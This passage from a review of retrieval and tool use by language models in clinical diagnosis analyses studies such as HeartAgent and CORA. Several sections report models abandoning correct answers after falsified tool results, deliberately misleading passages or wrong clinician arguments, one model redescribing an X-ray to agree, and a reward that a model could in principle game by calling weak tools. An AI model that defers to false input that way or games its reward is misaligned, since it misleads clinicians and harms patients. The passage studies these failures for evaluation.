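| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance, but hallucinations became much rarer in all five models. On 25 further questions about the same guideline, every model improved significantly, including GPT-5, which rose from 4.08 to 4.72. The search also found relevant text far more reliably than in the Kim study, placing the right part of the guideline among the top five passages 92% of the time.

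The drop in hallucinations is probably real, but it may look larger than it is. The reference answers came from the same guideline that the models could search. A model answering from memory might give advice from another country's guideline, and the judge could flag it for contradicting the reference. Answers with retrieval also averaged 264 words instead of 484, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Most of the drop in hallucinations remained after Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length.

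Three surgeons also rated the answers and were not supposed to know which ones had used the guideline. When asked to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time, even though software had removed the citations. Vollmer and colleagues therefore treat the surgeons' ratings only as supporting evidence. They are similarly cautious about the accuracy scores Claude gave, because they had checked its scoring against the same surgeons.

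In a further test, DeepSeek scored 4.96 with no hallucinations when given the correct section of the guideline directly, compared with 4.44 when it used the search results. If the search missed the right section for four of the 50 questions, those misses could explain at most 0.32 of the 0.52-point gap, even if each one turned a perfect answer into the worst possible one. The rest must come from questions where the search found the right section. In those cases, the retrieved passage may have contained only part of the advice, or the other four passages may have made the answer worse.

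### Search tools in breast cancer treatment

Answering a question about one guideline is easier than planning a patient's treatment, which may draw on many sources. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* tests this harder task on 72 real patients from a Brazilian clinic. Each model received a summary of the case and recommended treatment, either from memory or with a search tool. A language model then scored the recommendations against a checklist for each patient, with 1 as the highest possible score. Adding up the published scores for the four areas of care gives these totals:

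| Model | No tools | Web search | PubMed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.405 | 0.393 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.492 | 0.495 | 0.501 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.524 | 0.570 | 0.548 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.527 | 0.569 | 0.564 |

The two models that scored highest without tools gained the most from them, and the weakest model scored worse with them. The oral cancer result was the opposite, with weaker models gaining more. One plausible reason is that Vollmer and colleagues' software ran the same search for every model, whereas the breast cancer models had to write their own queries and judge the results. None of the differences is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the pattern needs confirmation.

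Most of the gain from web search came from recommendations about further tests. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, these recommendations accounted for 0.041 of the 0.046-point increase, while its advice on surgery got slightly worse. The checklists may also favour models that search. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them with access to the clinic's actual decisions and the same two search tools, so a model that found the same web pages could score better for that reason alone.

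An oncologist then checked every claim in ten answers from one of the best systems, which could search the web and PubMed and had a separate agent to check facts. The oncologist found 75 errors, including 15 wrong recommendations, 12 real references that didn't support the claims attached to them, and two invented references. Four claims were out of date, even though the system could have looked up newer information. The review took an average of 95 minutes per answer, far longer than most doctors could spend. There was no similar check of answers written from memory, so we can't tell which errors the search tools caused.

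### When guidelines change or disagree

Even a perfect search can return outdated advice. For example, guidelines have given different advice on whether patients like the man with an ejection fraction of 41.7% should take an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug first developed for diabetes.

| Guideline | SGLT2 inhibitors for heart failure with a mildly reduced ejection fraction |
|---|---|
| European, 2021 | No recommendation |
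| American, 2022 | Reasonable to use (class 2a) |
| European update, 2023 | Recommended (class I) |

A search for "drug treatment, mildly reduced ejection fraction" matches all three documents. The 2021 passage lists several other drugs that doctors may consider, but it doesn't include the drug that a later document added. If the model receives only that passage, it can quote the guideline accurately and still leave out a drug that the 2023 update recommends.

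Someone has to mark the individual recommendations in the 2021 guideline that no longer apply, or link each one to its replacement. Deleting the whole guideline would also remove the recommendations that the update didn't change. Telling the model to prefer newer text helps only if the search finds the newer text and the passage includes its date. Even then, in 2022, a simple rule to prefer the newest document would have replaced the European advice with the American advice, even for a doctor in Europe.

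Two current guidelines can also conflict without either being wrong. American guidelines define high blood pressure as 130/80 or more, while the European stroke score counts it only above 140/90 or when the patient takes drugs for it. Suppose an untreated 66-year-old man with atrial fibrillation has a blood pressure of 134/84. On the European score he gets 1 point, for his age, and the guideline advises considering an anticoagulant. If the model retrieves the American definition and applies it to the European score, a combination neither guideline supports, he gets 2 points and the model will recommend the anticoagulant.

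### Experiments with outdated and contradictory sources

None of the following experiments used cardiology guidelines, but several tested the same problems on other medical text. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tests five models on 512 medical questions designed to reveal outdated knowledge. Adding the abstract of the top PubMed result to each question raised every model's score by 3 to 16 points, but only to between 35 and 42 on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. The top PubMed result may itself be old or cover only one of several trials.

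*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) gave five open models PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025, asked them common questions about medicines, and compared their answers with official Australian patient leaflets. The answers shared fewer words with the leaflets when the models received the abstracts that contradicted one another most than when they received those that best matched the question. The paper reports an average fall of 18.2%, but its own table gives about 12%.

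Most of that fall probably has little to do with contradictions. Word overlap still fell by about 9% with the abstracts that contradicted one another least. Both sets matched the question less closely than the original abstracts did, which could explain most of the drop. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since an answer can be correct in different words. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much contradictions mislead a model.

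### Retracted articles

Journals retract articles when they discover serious errors or fraud, but copies often stay in circulation. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles from many fields. Without internet search, the models wrongly answered in 82% to 88% of cases that the article had not been retracted. When they recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

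The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Given titles and abstracts, they made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. So a model's claim that an article has been retracted may be worth checking, but the lack of such a claim is almost no assurance that the article still stands. Search software can solve much of this problem without a language model by checking each article against a list of retractions before adding it to the context.

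### Misleading and deliberately altered text

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) measured how incorrect retrieved text affects models' answers. The models received one real web page at a time, which human assessors had labelled helpful or harmful. On 27 general health questions, GPT-5 answered correctly 81.6% of the time without a page, 98.7% with a helpful page and 43.4% with a harmful one.

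The harm may be somewhat smaller than those figures suggest. The score from memory counts each question once, but the score with harmful pages counts a question once for each of its harmful pages (175 in total), so questions that attract more misinformation weigh more heavily. Harmful pages also did much less damage on 22 questions about COVID-19, where they lowered GPT-5's score only from 86.3% to 80.2%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models more thoroughly against misinformation about the pandemic. If so, a model might resist a well-known myth about heart disease but accept an obscure one.

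One good document may not be enough to offset a misleading one. The researchers also used documents that a language model had written to argue for the wrong answer. Given only one of these, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% of the general health questions correctly, even when the wording of the question hinted at the right answer. Adding a helpful document raised its accuracy to between 39% and 45%, depending on which document came first. When eight of ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1 was nearly always right. A search that returns several independent sources is therefore safer than one that returns a single page, unless the sources all repeat the same mistake.

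Subtle changes to medical text can also make answers much worse. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) had a language model write misleading passages for exam questions. Some imitated excerpts from outdated guidelines, some confused two similar diseases, and some reversed a warning about when not to use a treatment. Medical reviewers judged that 93.9% of a sample of the altered material was plausible and supported a wrong answer.

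DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 86.4% of these questions correctly from memory and 54.7% with the misleading passages, so at least 36% of its right answers must have become wrong. Because the passages were designed to cause wrong answers, that 36% loss is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary search would cause. On a different set of questions, genuine evidence from the research literature raised the model's accuracy from 48.1% to 69.7%, which means it corrected at least 41% of the wrong answers. The main results also combine the different kinds of misleading passage, so they don't show how much harm the outdated guidelines did alone.

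Making a model less likely to accept retrieved text can also reduce the benefit of good evidence. The Astute RAG method has the model compare each passage with its own knowledge before answering. With this method, DeepSeek scored 91.1% when given the misleading passages, higher than when it answered from memory. But with the genuine evidence it scored only 54.8%, losing about two thirds of the gain it would have had from simply using the passages.

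## How a model handles wrong or conflicting tool results

Wrong measurements can mislead a model as badly as wrong retrieved passages can, and a bare number contains fewer clues that it is wrong. For example, the woman described earlier takes two drugs that lengthen the QT interval. The ECG program may correctly report her corrected interval (QTc) as 465 milliseconds, or it may wrongly report 516, which is high enough that doctors commonly stop or replace such a drug. The model can then accept the reported value or override it.

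| | The model follows the tool | The model overrides the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is right (465 ms) | It sensibly advises a potassium test and a repeat ECG | It distrusts the number because her heart is beating fast, and wrongly advises stopping a drug |
| The tool is wrong (516 ms) | It wrongly advises stopping a drug at once | It recalculates with another formula, gets 474 ms and asks for a repeat ECG |

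Following a tool's result can correct a model's wrong answer, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one if the result is wrong. Overriding tools more often therefore prevents some of these errors but also loses some corrections, unless the model can identify which results are wrong.

### Why faithfulness passes on a tool's errors

Developers can train a model to repeat tool results accurately and then measure how well it does so, as with ECG-Agent, whose answers agreed with its tools 85% to 94% of the time. This kind of faithfulness check would catch invented values, such as those that two models in Soni's tests attributed to a tool when no tool had returned them. But the check compares the answer only with the tool's output, not with the patient's true condition, so a model that repeats "516 ms" passes even if the tool measured it wrongly. If a tool is right on 85 of 100 yes-or-no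 questions, a model that always adopts its result is also right on 85, regardless of the model's own knowledge of cardiology.

A model can report a result faithfully and also give the doctor a reason to doubt it. For example, it could write that the program gives a QTc of 516 ms, that another formula gives 474 ms, and that someone should repeat the ECG before changing any drug.

### Experiments with falsified results

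No published experiment seems to have given a language model a falsified ECG or echocardiogram result and counted how often it abandons a correct answer. The closest tests use other medical images. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone. An analysis tool then returned the opposite of the true finding, and the model answered again. In a second version, the model instead read the same false claim in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly at first.

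| Model | Abandoned after a false tool result | Abandoned after a false claim from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

These numbers are too small to give reliable rates, but the differences between models are large. Better image reading doesn't explain them, because Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy without a tool (90%) and Opus 5 the lowest (72%). Opus 5 seems mostly to have ignored the tool. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool returned the true finding or the false one, so it would have gained little from an accurate tool. Sonnet 5 followed three of the eight false results it received. It never called the tool on the other seven of its 15 questions, which makes it look more resistant than it was.

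It's unclear why the radiologist's claim was so much more persuasive. It came as ordinary text in the conversation, while the tool's claim came as structured data and only on request, so the format may matter as much as the source. Telling the models to check automated findings against the image reduced Haiku 4.5's reversals from 15 to 9 and Sonnet 4.6's from 6 to 3, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

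The models' explanations rarely showed that anything had changed. Another language model read the explanations for the newly wrong answers and found only two that mentioned a conflict. On one X-ray, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as normally curved. After the false claim, it described the diaphragm as flattened, in agreement with the radiologist.

*Conviction Without Evidence* describes a similar case with a real ECG. A model correctly diagnosed a heart attack in the front wall of the heart and ruled out one in the back wall because two signs of it, tall R waves and a lowered ST segment, were absent from two of the leads. After a single message arguing for the back wall, the model reported that both signs were present. In this case, though, the pressure came from an argument rather than a falsified measurement.

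Asking a model the same question again may not expose this kind of error. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) compares a one-step model with tool-using agents on 344 medical images. When the researchers introduced faults, the share of wrong but consistent answers rose from 6% to 29% for the one-step model. For the agents, it rose from 5% to 38% or 44%, depending on whether retrieval started from the whole image or a cropped part.

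Tools may also protect a model against false information from other sources. In *RadAgent* (2026), an agent that reads chest CT scans with tools resisted false hints in its instructions 83.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for a model without tools. The paper attributes this to the tool results, which the agent could check the hints against. But the two systems differ in other ways, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

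### Right and wrong arguments from clinicians

A useful model must accept correct input and resist wrong input. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, though the input they gave the models was clinicians' reasoning, not tool results. They tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine.

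In the first experiment, the models received a clinician's list of possible diagnoses along with the case. When the list contained the right diagnosis, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it in their own lists, though some of that gain is probably copying. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the models were 5.4 points less likely to include it on average, and GPT-4o was 29.8 points less likely.

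In the second experiment, each model chose a diagnosis and then received an argument for a different one, either the right diagnosis or a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Wrong diagnoses corrected after a right argument | Right diagnoses abandoned after a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
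| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost any argument, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning rejected most of them. Which behaviour is better depends on how often the source is right. Let *a* be the model's starting accuracy, *t* the share of cases in which the source is right, *k* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after right input, and *s* the share of right answers that it abandons after wrong input. If the source is equally reliable whatever the model's first answer, then

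change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*tk* − *a*(1 − *t*)*s*

Suppose GPT-4o and GPT-5 with extended reasoning each answer 60% of questions correctly on their own. If they use a source that is right 90% of the time, GPT-4o gains about 30 points and GPT-5 about 9. If the source is right only half the time, GPT-4o loses 9 points and GPT-5 gains 3. GPT-4o agrees with nearly everything the source provides, so its accuracy ends up close to the source's.

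These rates may not carry over to tools, which usually return a result without reasons. When Lopez and colleagues removed the reasons from the wrong arguments, GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned fewer of its correct diagnoses (16.5%, down from 45.7%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned more (73.9%, up from 42.9%).

A warning from the source helped more consistently. With a misleading list from a clinician, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in 65.1% of runs, down from 75.5% without any list. When the clinician began the message by admitting low confidence, the misleading list no longer lowered this rate, and a correct list still helped as much as before. An ECG program could attach a similar warning to a doubtful measurement, but this would help only if the program's confidence fell when it was wrong.

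### Bad inputs and bad reasoning after a valid call

Training can change how a model uses its tools. *MEDVISTAGYM* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a practice environment in which models answer questions about medical images with 15 tools that enlarge, outline and classify images or search for information. Without training, access to the tools lowered the accuracy of InternVL3-8B, a small open model, from 54.7% to 38.9%.

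To find out why, the researchers examined 100 wrong answers per benchmark from InternVL3-8B and from GPT-5. They could assign several error types to one answer.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Wrong name for an input | 0% | 16.1% |
| Input in the wrong format | 19.2% | 21.0% |
| Input with the wrong content, such as the wrong part of the image | 22.1% | 56.7% |
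| Malformed or misread tool output | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| Wrong reasoning after a valid call | 11.6% | 73.8% |

InternVL3-8B's most common problems were bad inputs and bad reasoning after a valid call. At least 30% of its wrong answers contained both. GPT-5 had far fewer of either, and its most common problem was the tool's output. The classification doesn't show how often a model followed a wrong result or dismissed a right one, because both can count as wrong reasoning.

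Lu and colleagues then trained InternVL3-8B on successful examples and afterwards with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward for a right answer and an extra reward if it had also used a tool, but it received nothing for using a tool if the answer was wrong. Correctly formed calls to the right tool rose from 24.2% to 99.0%, and accuracy reached 63.1%. Accuracy was 52.7% after similar training without tools, so practice with the tools seems to have helped.

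However, the improvement was very uneven. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 8.4 points higher than that of the untrained model without tools, and one benchmark, SLAKE, accounts for 6.4 of those points. SLAKE was one of three benchmarks that supplied training questions. Accuracy fell by about two points on VQA-RAD, another of the three.

In one of the paper's examples, two tools failed to find the cell structures that a question asked about. The trained model recognised the failure and answered correctly from the staining in the image. In another example, the tools correctly located a break near the wrist end of a forearm bone, but the model called it a Jones fracture, which is a break in the foot.

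### Choosing between tools that disagree

With a second tool, the model can compare two results. Suppose two programs each decide whether each of 100 ECGs shows a certain disease. Program A is right on 85, program B is right on 80, and both are wrong on six.

| | Program B right | Program B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program A right | 71 | 14 |
| Program A wrong | 9 | 6 |

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, define three quantities for this situation. The risk of the best single tool is its average error, here 15% for program A. The oracle risk is the error of an ideal selector that picks the best result for each case. It would be right on 94 ECGs, so its risk is 6%. The gap between them is the most that better selection could gain:

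gap = 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09

The programs disagree on 23 ECGs. Program A is right on 14 of them, so a model that chooses between the programs case by case must get at least 15 right to do better than always trusting A. Choosing at random would get about 11 or 12 right, and overall accuracy would fall to about 82%.

The gap can be larger than any real model could close, because the ECG may not show which program is right. A third program that guessed at random would raise the ideal score from 94 to about 97, since it would be right by luck on half of the six cases that both other programs got wrong. Gan and colleagues found that the ideal score rose steadily as they added real tools, but it would rise somewhat even with useless ones.

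They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use six chest X-ray classifiers and give a probability that a disease is present. The reward had three parts:

- The model earned 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is its probability and *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. A probability of 0.8 for a patient with the disease earns 0.96.
- It gained 0.1 when it was right and most of the tools it had called were wrong. It lost 0.1 when it was wrong and most of them were right.
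- It earned 0.1 for an answer in the correct format.

Under the second rule, disagreeing with the majority raises the model's average reward only if the model is right in more than half of those disagreements. Averaged over all cases, that part of the reward equals 0.1 times the amount by which the majority's error rate exceeds the model's. The paper's proof treats the majority's error rate as fixed, but the model can change it by choosing which tools to call. In principle, it could earn the bonus by calling weak tools and disagreeing with them.

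The researchers also trained more often on cases where the tools disagreed. Accuracy on three of the X-ray collections fell by 2.2 points without this change and by 0.9 points without the override reward.

The next table gives averages over six collections. F1 combines the share of flagged diseases that are real with the share of real diseases that the system flags.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
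| CheXzero, the best single tool on average | 74.7% | 51.0% |
| The best tool for each disease | 73.4% | 51.8% |
| Majority vote of the tools | 77.6% | 52.8% |
| Trained model | 82.2% | 57.8% |

The trained model beat CheXzero by 7.5 points in accuracy and 6.8 in F1. A simple majority vote, which needs no language model, beat CheXzero by 2.9 and 1.8 points. Choosing the best single tool for each collection with hindsight would give 76.8% accuracy, 5.4 points below the trained model. On the MIMIC-CXR collection, the trained model scored 81.0% and the best tool 80.8%. The results don't include how often the model overrode the majority or how often it was right to do so.

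Picking the best tool for each disease did worse than using CheXzero for everything. Picking by disease scored about 80% on the two collections that supplied the training data but only 49% on a third. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) describes another chest X-ray agent, which learns from rewards which tool to trust for each type of question. Its learned choices could likewise fail at a new hospital.

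For ECGs, the method would work only if the tools made mistakes on different patients. If two programs both marked the end of the T wave late, they would agree on the wrong QTc, and the model would not see a conflict. When the programs did disagree, the model would need some clue to which was right. In the patient with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, the short PR interval was a clue that the label "heart attack" was wrong. General models read ECG pictures so poorly that such clues might have to come from other tools. Developers would also need many ECGs with labels that didn't come from the tools, and a rule for when two measurements agree, such as QTc values within 10 milliseconds of each other.

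### Checking results before the model sees them

Another approach is to remove wrong results before they reach the model that answers. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, argue that once a wrong result is in the context, the model can't simply ignore it. They measure a result's value by its effect on the probability that the model gives the correct answer:

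value = log P(correct answer | case and result) − log P(correct answer | case)

If a wrong ECG label lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the label's value is −1 in base-2 logarithms. Seeing the label could never hurt a reader who was free to disregard it.

In one system, each tool writes its result on a "card" together with the supporting material, such as an outline drawn on the image. A checking model compares the cards with the case and with one another, and discards those that the case doesn't support. The checking model isn't given the answering model's reasoning, so it can't favour cards that fit that model's tentative diagnosis. The answering model receives only the remaining cards.

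Zhang and colleagues compared the checker with a filter that kept the same number of cards at random, because discarding cards could help merely by shortening the context. The checker did significantly better on all three tasks: detecting glaucoma in eye photographs, detecting pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, and answering medical questions. The checker might work for ultrasound, where a misplaced outline is often visible. It looks less promising for ECG intervals, because it would have to notice a mark that was one small square out of place.

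A similar layer can help agents that search and update patient records. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced six kinds of tool failure into tasks that agents could otherwise complete. Across nine model configurations, the agents failed in 32% to 68% of these runs. Adding a layer that verifies what the agent reads and determines whether an uncertain change to the record took effect raised the rate of safe success by 14 to 47 percentage points.

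### Explaining a heart failure risk estimate

Some systems use language models to explain predictions that the models have no way to test. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) developed a classifier with records from 30,021 Swedish patients who had a first hospital diagnosis of heart failure. Of these patients, 22% died within a year of discharge. The classifier estimates the risk of death in that year, with an AUC of 0.804, to help doctors decide who should receive care at home. Four agents based on GPT-4.1 then explain the estimate, using only the patient's data and statistics about the classifier.

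A clinician from the development team rated the explanations for ten invented patients on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question the agent answers | Reliability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is the prediction? | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| What are the costs and benefits of acting on it? | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| How can doctors reduce the uncertainty? | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| How can they reduce future risks? | 2.6 | 1.7 |

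The most common faults included wrong or overreaching medical terms, advice that was too confident, and recommendations that no hospital could realistically follow. The clinician's checklist also counted advice to distrust or overrule the classifier as a fault, so a model could have lost marks for correctly overriding a wrong estimate.

One of the invented patients was an 86-year-old man with a dangerously low oxygen saturation of 85%, whom the classifier labelled low risk. The paper lists his estimated risk of death as 1% in one place and 10% in another, and the agents received the 10% figure. The first agent noted his frailty and low oxygen but endorsed the label, writing "No concerns" about a possible error. It pointed out that the classifier misses only 7% of deaths at a threshold of 10%. But the system used a threshold of 24%, at which the classifier missed 365 of 1,305 deaths (28%).

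The label would still be right for most patients with his score. Of the 170 test patients with an estimated risk between 10% and 11%, 11 died. But probably few of them had oxygen as low as his, and the agent had no second tool to check whether the estimate suited him. Another agent advised measuring his oxygen again.

Two outside clinicians, a cardiologist and an emergency specialist, used the system on the same ten patients. Asked in a questionnaire whether it had made them feel falsely reassured, they said it had not. But falsely reassured doctors may not know that they are, and because the patients were invented, there were no outcomes to show whether the clinicians' confidence was justified.

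## Complete cardiology agents and the clinicians who use them

Scoring doctors' own answers with and without a system is a stronger test than asking them whether it misled them. The correction and reversal rates are then calculated from the doctors' answers instead of the model's, which matters because doctors can reject a wrong suggestion or ignore a right one. Few studies of cardiology agents include such a test. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had two cardiologists rate some of CardAIc-Agents' output, but didn't test whether the system improved the cardiologists' own diagnoses.

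### How HeartAgent reaches a diagnosis

HeartAgent, the diagnostic system that Zhou and colleagues developed, produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with the patient's findings that support each one. Its ECG, imaging and risk-score tools first turn the patient's data into written reports. Four agents then work on the case:

- The specialist predictor proposes a first list of diagnoses.
- The generalist examiner adds diseases from outside cardiology.
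- The specialist reviewer corrects the first list and adds other heart diseases. The predictor then goes through all the proposals, drops the unlikely ones and ranks the rest.
- The reference agent searches guidelines and textbooks for passages that support each finding in the final list.

The agents can consult a knowledge base on 107 heart diseases and 41 other conditions that resemble them. Experts compiled it by hand from 109 guidelines and ten textbooks. The agents can also search Wikipedia and PubMed, and retrieve the five most similar of 4,000 past cases with confirmed diagnoses.

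One published case involved a 66-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, a long history of angina and kidneys that were leaking protein. The specialist predictor proposed four diagnoses, including restrictive cardiomyopathy (a stiffening of the heart muscle) and amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the organs. The generalist added diabetic kidney disease. The reviewer added three more heart conditions, two of which the predictor later rejected. The final top three were amyloidosis, restrictive cardiomyopathy and diabetic kidney disease, the same three the experts had listed.

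### Which parts of HeartAgent matter

On 200 hospital patients from the MIMIC database, HeartAgent's top-3 accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.60 across base models. The same models scored 0.38 to 0.42 when they reasoned step by step without the rest of the system. The gain for Llama is uncertain because its published baseline, 0.421, is outside the confidence interval published for it, 0.435 to 0.511. If the true baseline was near the middle of that interval, Llama gained about 13 percentage points instead of 18.

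Zhou and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points top-3 accuracy fell with each removal.

| Part removed | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and knowledge base | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Collection of past cases | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Web search | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Generalist examiner | 7.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
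| Specialist reviewer | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

All five losses were statistically significant for Llama, but none were for MedGemma. The curated guidelines and knowledge base mattered more than web search for all three models. Removing one source still left the agents with the other two, so each source might matter more on its own.

The ablations in the main and supplementary results cover only these five parts. None removed the ECG program, the image tools or the risk calculator, so the study doesn't measure what those tools contribute. Some indirect evidence suggests they may not contribute much. The system scored 0.56 to 0.59 on 300 University of Minnesota patients for whom it had only written notes, nearly as high as on the MIMIC patients with ECGs and ultrasound. The two groups of patients differed, so this is a loose comparison.

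The ablation results support the same conclusion. The five losses add up to 21 points for Llama and 17 for MedGemma, roughly the size of their total gains. If the effects were independent, the other tools would account for little of the improvement. But the sum is only a rough guide, because two parts can have overlapping effects and some parts may be useful only in combination. The patients' notes may also have contained a doctor's written interpretation of the ECG or ultrasound, in which case the tools would mostly have repeated it.

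HeartAgent also improved the results of stronger base models. On 30 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine, GPT-5 and three other commercial models had top-3 scores of 0.47 to 0.56 on their own. HeartAgent raised these scores by an average of 22.7%, which is about 12 percentage points if the figure is relative to the starting score, as it is elsewhere in the paper. The cases consisted of text and laboratory results, so this gain also didn't depend on reading an ECG or an image.

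### Correct references and wrong explanations

HeartAgent's last step is meant to let doctors check its work. The reference agent rewrites each explanation as a short medical claim and finds 20 passages by keyword search. It ranks them by how closely their meaning matches the claim, then uses the language model to check whether any of the top five supports it. Experts reviewed the results for 571 explanations that HeartAgent, using Llama as its base model, gave for MIMIC patients.

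| | Reference attached | No reference found |
|---|---|---|
| Medical sources support the explanation | 381 | 96 |
| No real support | 31 | 63 |

Of the 412 references, 381 (92%) were correct. But the lower row is a better guide to safety. Of the 94 explanations without real support, 31 still received a reference, so the check missed a third of them. Across the four combinations of base model and patient group that the experts reviewed, it missed an average of 39%.

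The 96 references were missing mainly because patient records and textbooks use different wording. Records often state a measurement, such as a valve area of 0.6 square centimetres, while a textbook discusses a narrowed valve. Neither keyword search nor the ranking program reliably connected the two. A doctor who took a missing reference as a sign of error would therefore have been wrong in 96 of 159 cases.

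A diagnosis can come with several accurate references and still be wrong. For the woman with amyloidosis, the agent cited a cardiology manual that lists carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist, among the signs of the disease. The manual supports the link between the two, but most people with carpal tunnel syndrome don't have amyloidosis.

### Two cardiologists with HeartAgent

Zhou and colleagues tested HeartAgent with two cardiologists on 100 of the MIMIC cases. The cardiologists agreed on a joint answer for each case and could consult guidelines and other references. When they used HeartAgent, they could also question it and ask it to refine its suggestions. HeartAgent alone had a top-3 accuracy of 0.597, and the cardiologists alone had 0.650. With HeartAgent, the cardiologists' accuracy rose by 12.3 percentage points, to about 0.773.

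These scores are probably shares of the 300 diagnoses that the experts listed, which would mean the cardiologists found 195 alone and 232 with HeartAgent. The cardiologists and HeartAgent did better together than either did alone, so they must have missed different diagnoses. In one case, HeartAgent listed a heart attack, an inflamed heart lining and takotsubo syndrome, a temporary weakening of the heart that often follows severe stress. It noted that the patient had been through a stressful event. The cardiologists found that explanation persuasive and correctly ranked takotsubo first.

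The abstract and the results section differ on these gains. The abstract reports improvements of 26.9% in diagnostic accuracy and 22.7% in explanatory quality. In the results section, both numbers refer to explanatory quality, the first for the top-ranked diagnosis and the second for the top three. The corresponding gains in accuracy are 21.7 and 12.3 points. The results section is probably correct, because it labels all four figures.

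The net gain of 37 diagnoses doesn't show how many correct diagnoses the cardiologists abandoned. Two cardiologists working as one team are too few to show how other doctors would use the system. If the two had already seen the cases without HeartAgent, part of the gain could come from reviewing them a second time.

### What retrieval added in CORA

The most detailed count of corrections and reversals among doctors comes from dermatology. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, a system that answers clinical questions and cites the passages it used. One language model plans the search, checks whether the results are sufficient, and searches up to twice more if they aren't. A second model writes the answer from the ten best passages.

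The researchers first tested five models with and without CORA's retrieval on two sets of questions. One set came from medical exams and the other from case reports that became public in 2025 or later, after all five models' training data ended.

| Model | Gain on exam questions | Recent cases, alone | Recent cases, with retrieval | Gain on recent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 77.1% | 80.5% | 3.4 |
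| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 | 55.1% | 65.0% | 9.9 |
| Llama 4 | 1.4 | 51.3% | 62.2% | 10.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 | 46.5% | 64.5% | 18.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 | 76.9% on exams; 37.5% | 60.2% | 22.7 |

The gains, measured in percentage points, shrink as the model's accuracy without retrieval rises, as they did on the cardiology board questions. GPT-5 already answered 92.7% of the exam questions correctly, so there were few errors left for retrieval to correct. Even on the recent cases, GPT-5's gain was only just distinguishable from zero.

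The gains on recent cases show that the improvement didn't depend on the models having seen the questions in training. The gains were larger on these cases, but that doesn't show that retrieval supplied newer knowledge, because CORA searched a collection of older case reports that ended in 2024. It could find similar patients but not the case itself or a new guideline. The models also had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, which lowered their starting accuracy and left more errors to correct.

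All of these comparisons exclude the questions for which CORA classified its search results as insufficient. This removed more than half of each set, leaving 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions and 437 of 998 questions about recent cases. Doctors would also ask questions like the excluded ones. If poor passages harm answers as they did in the general medical tests described earlier, the gain across all questions would be smaller and could be negative for GPT-5.

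### How 46 physicians used CORA

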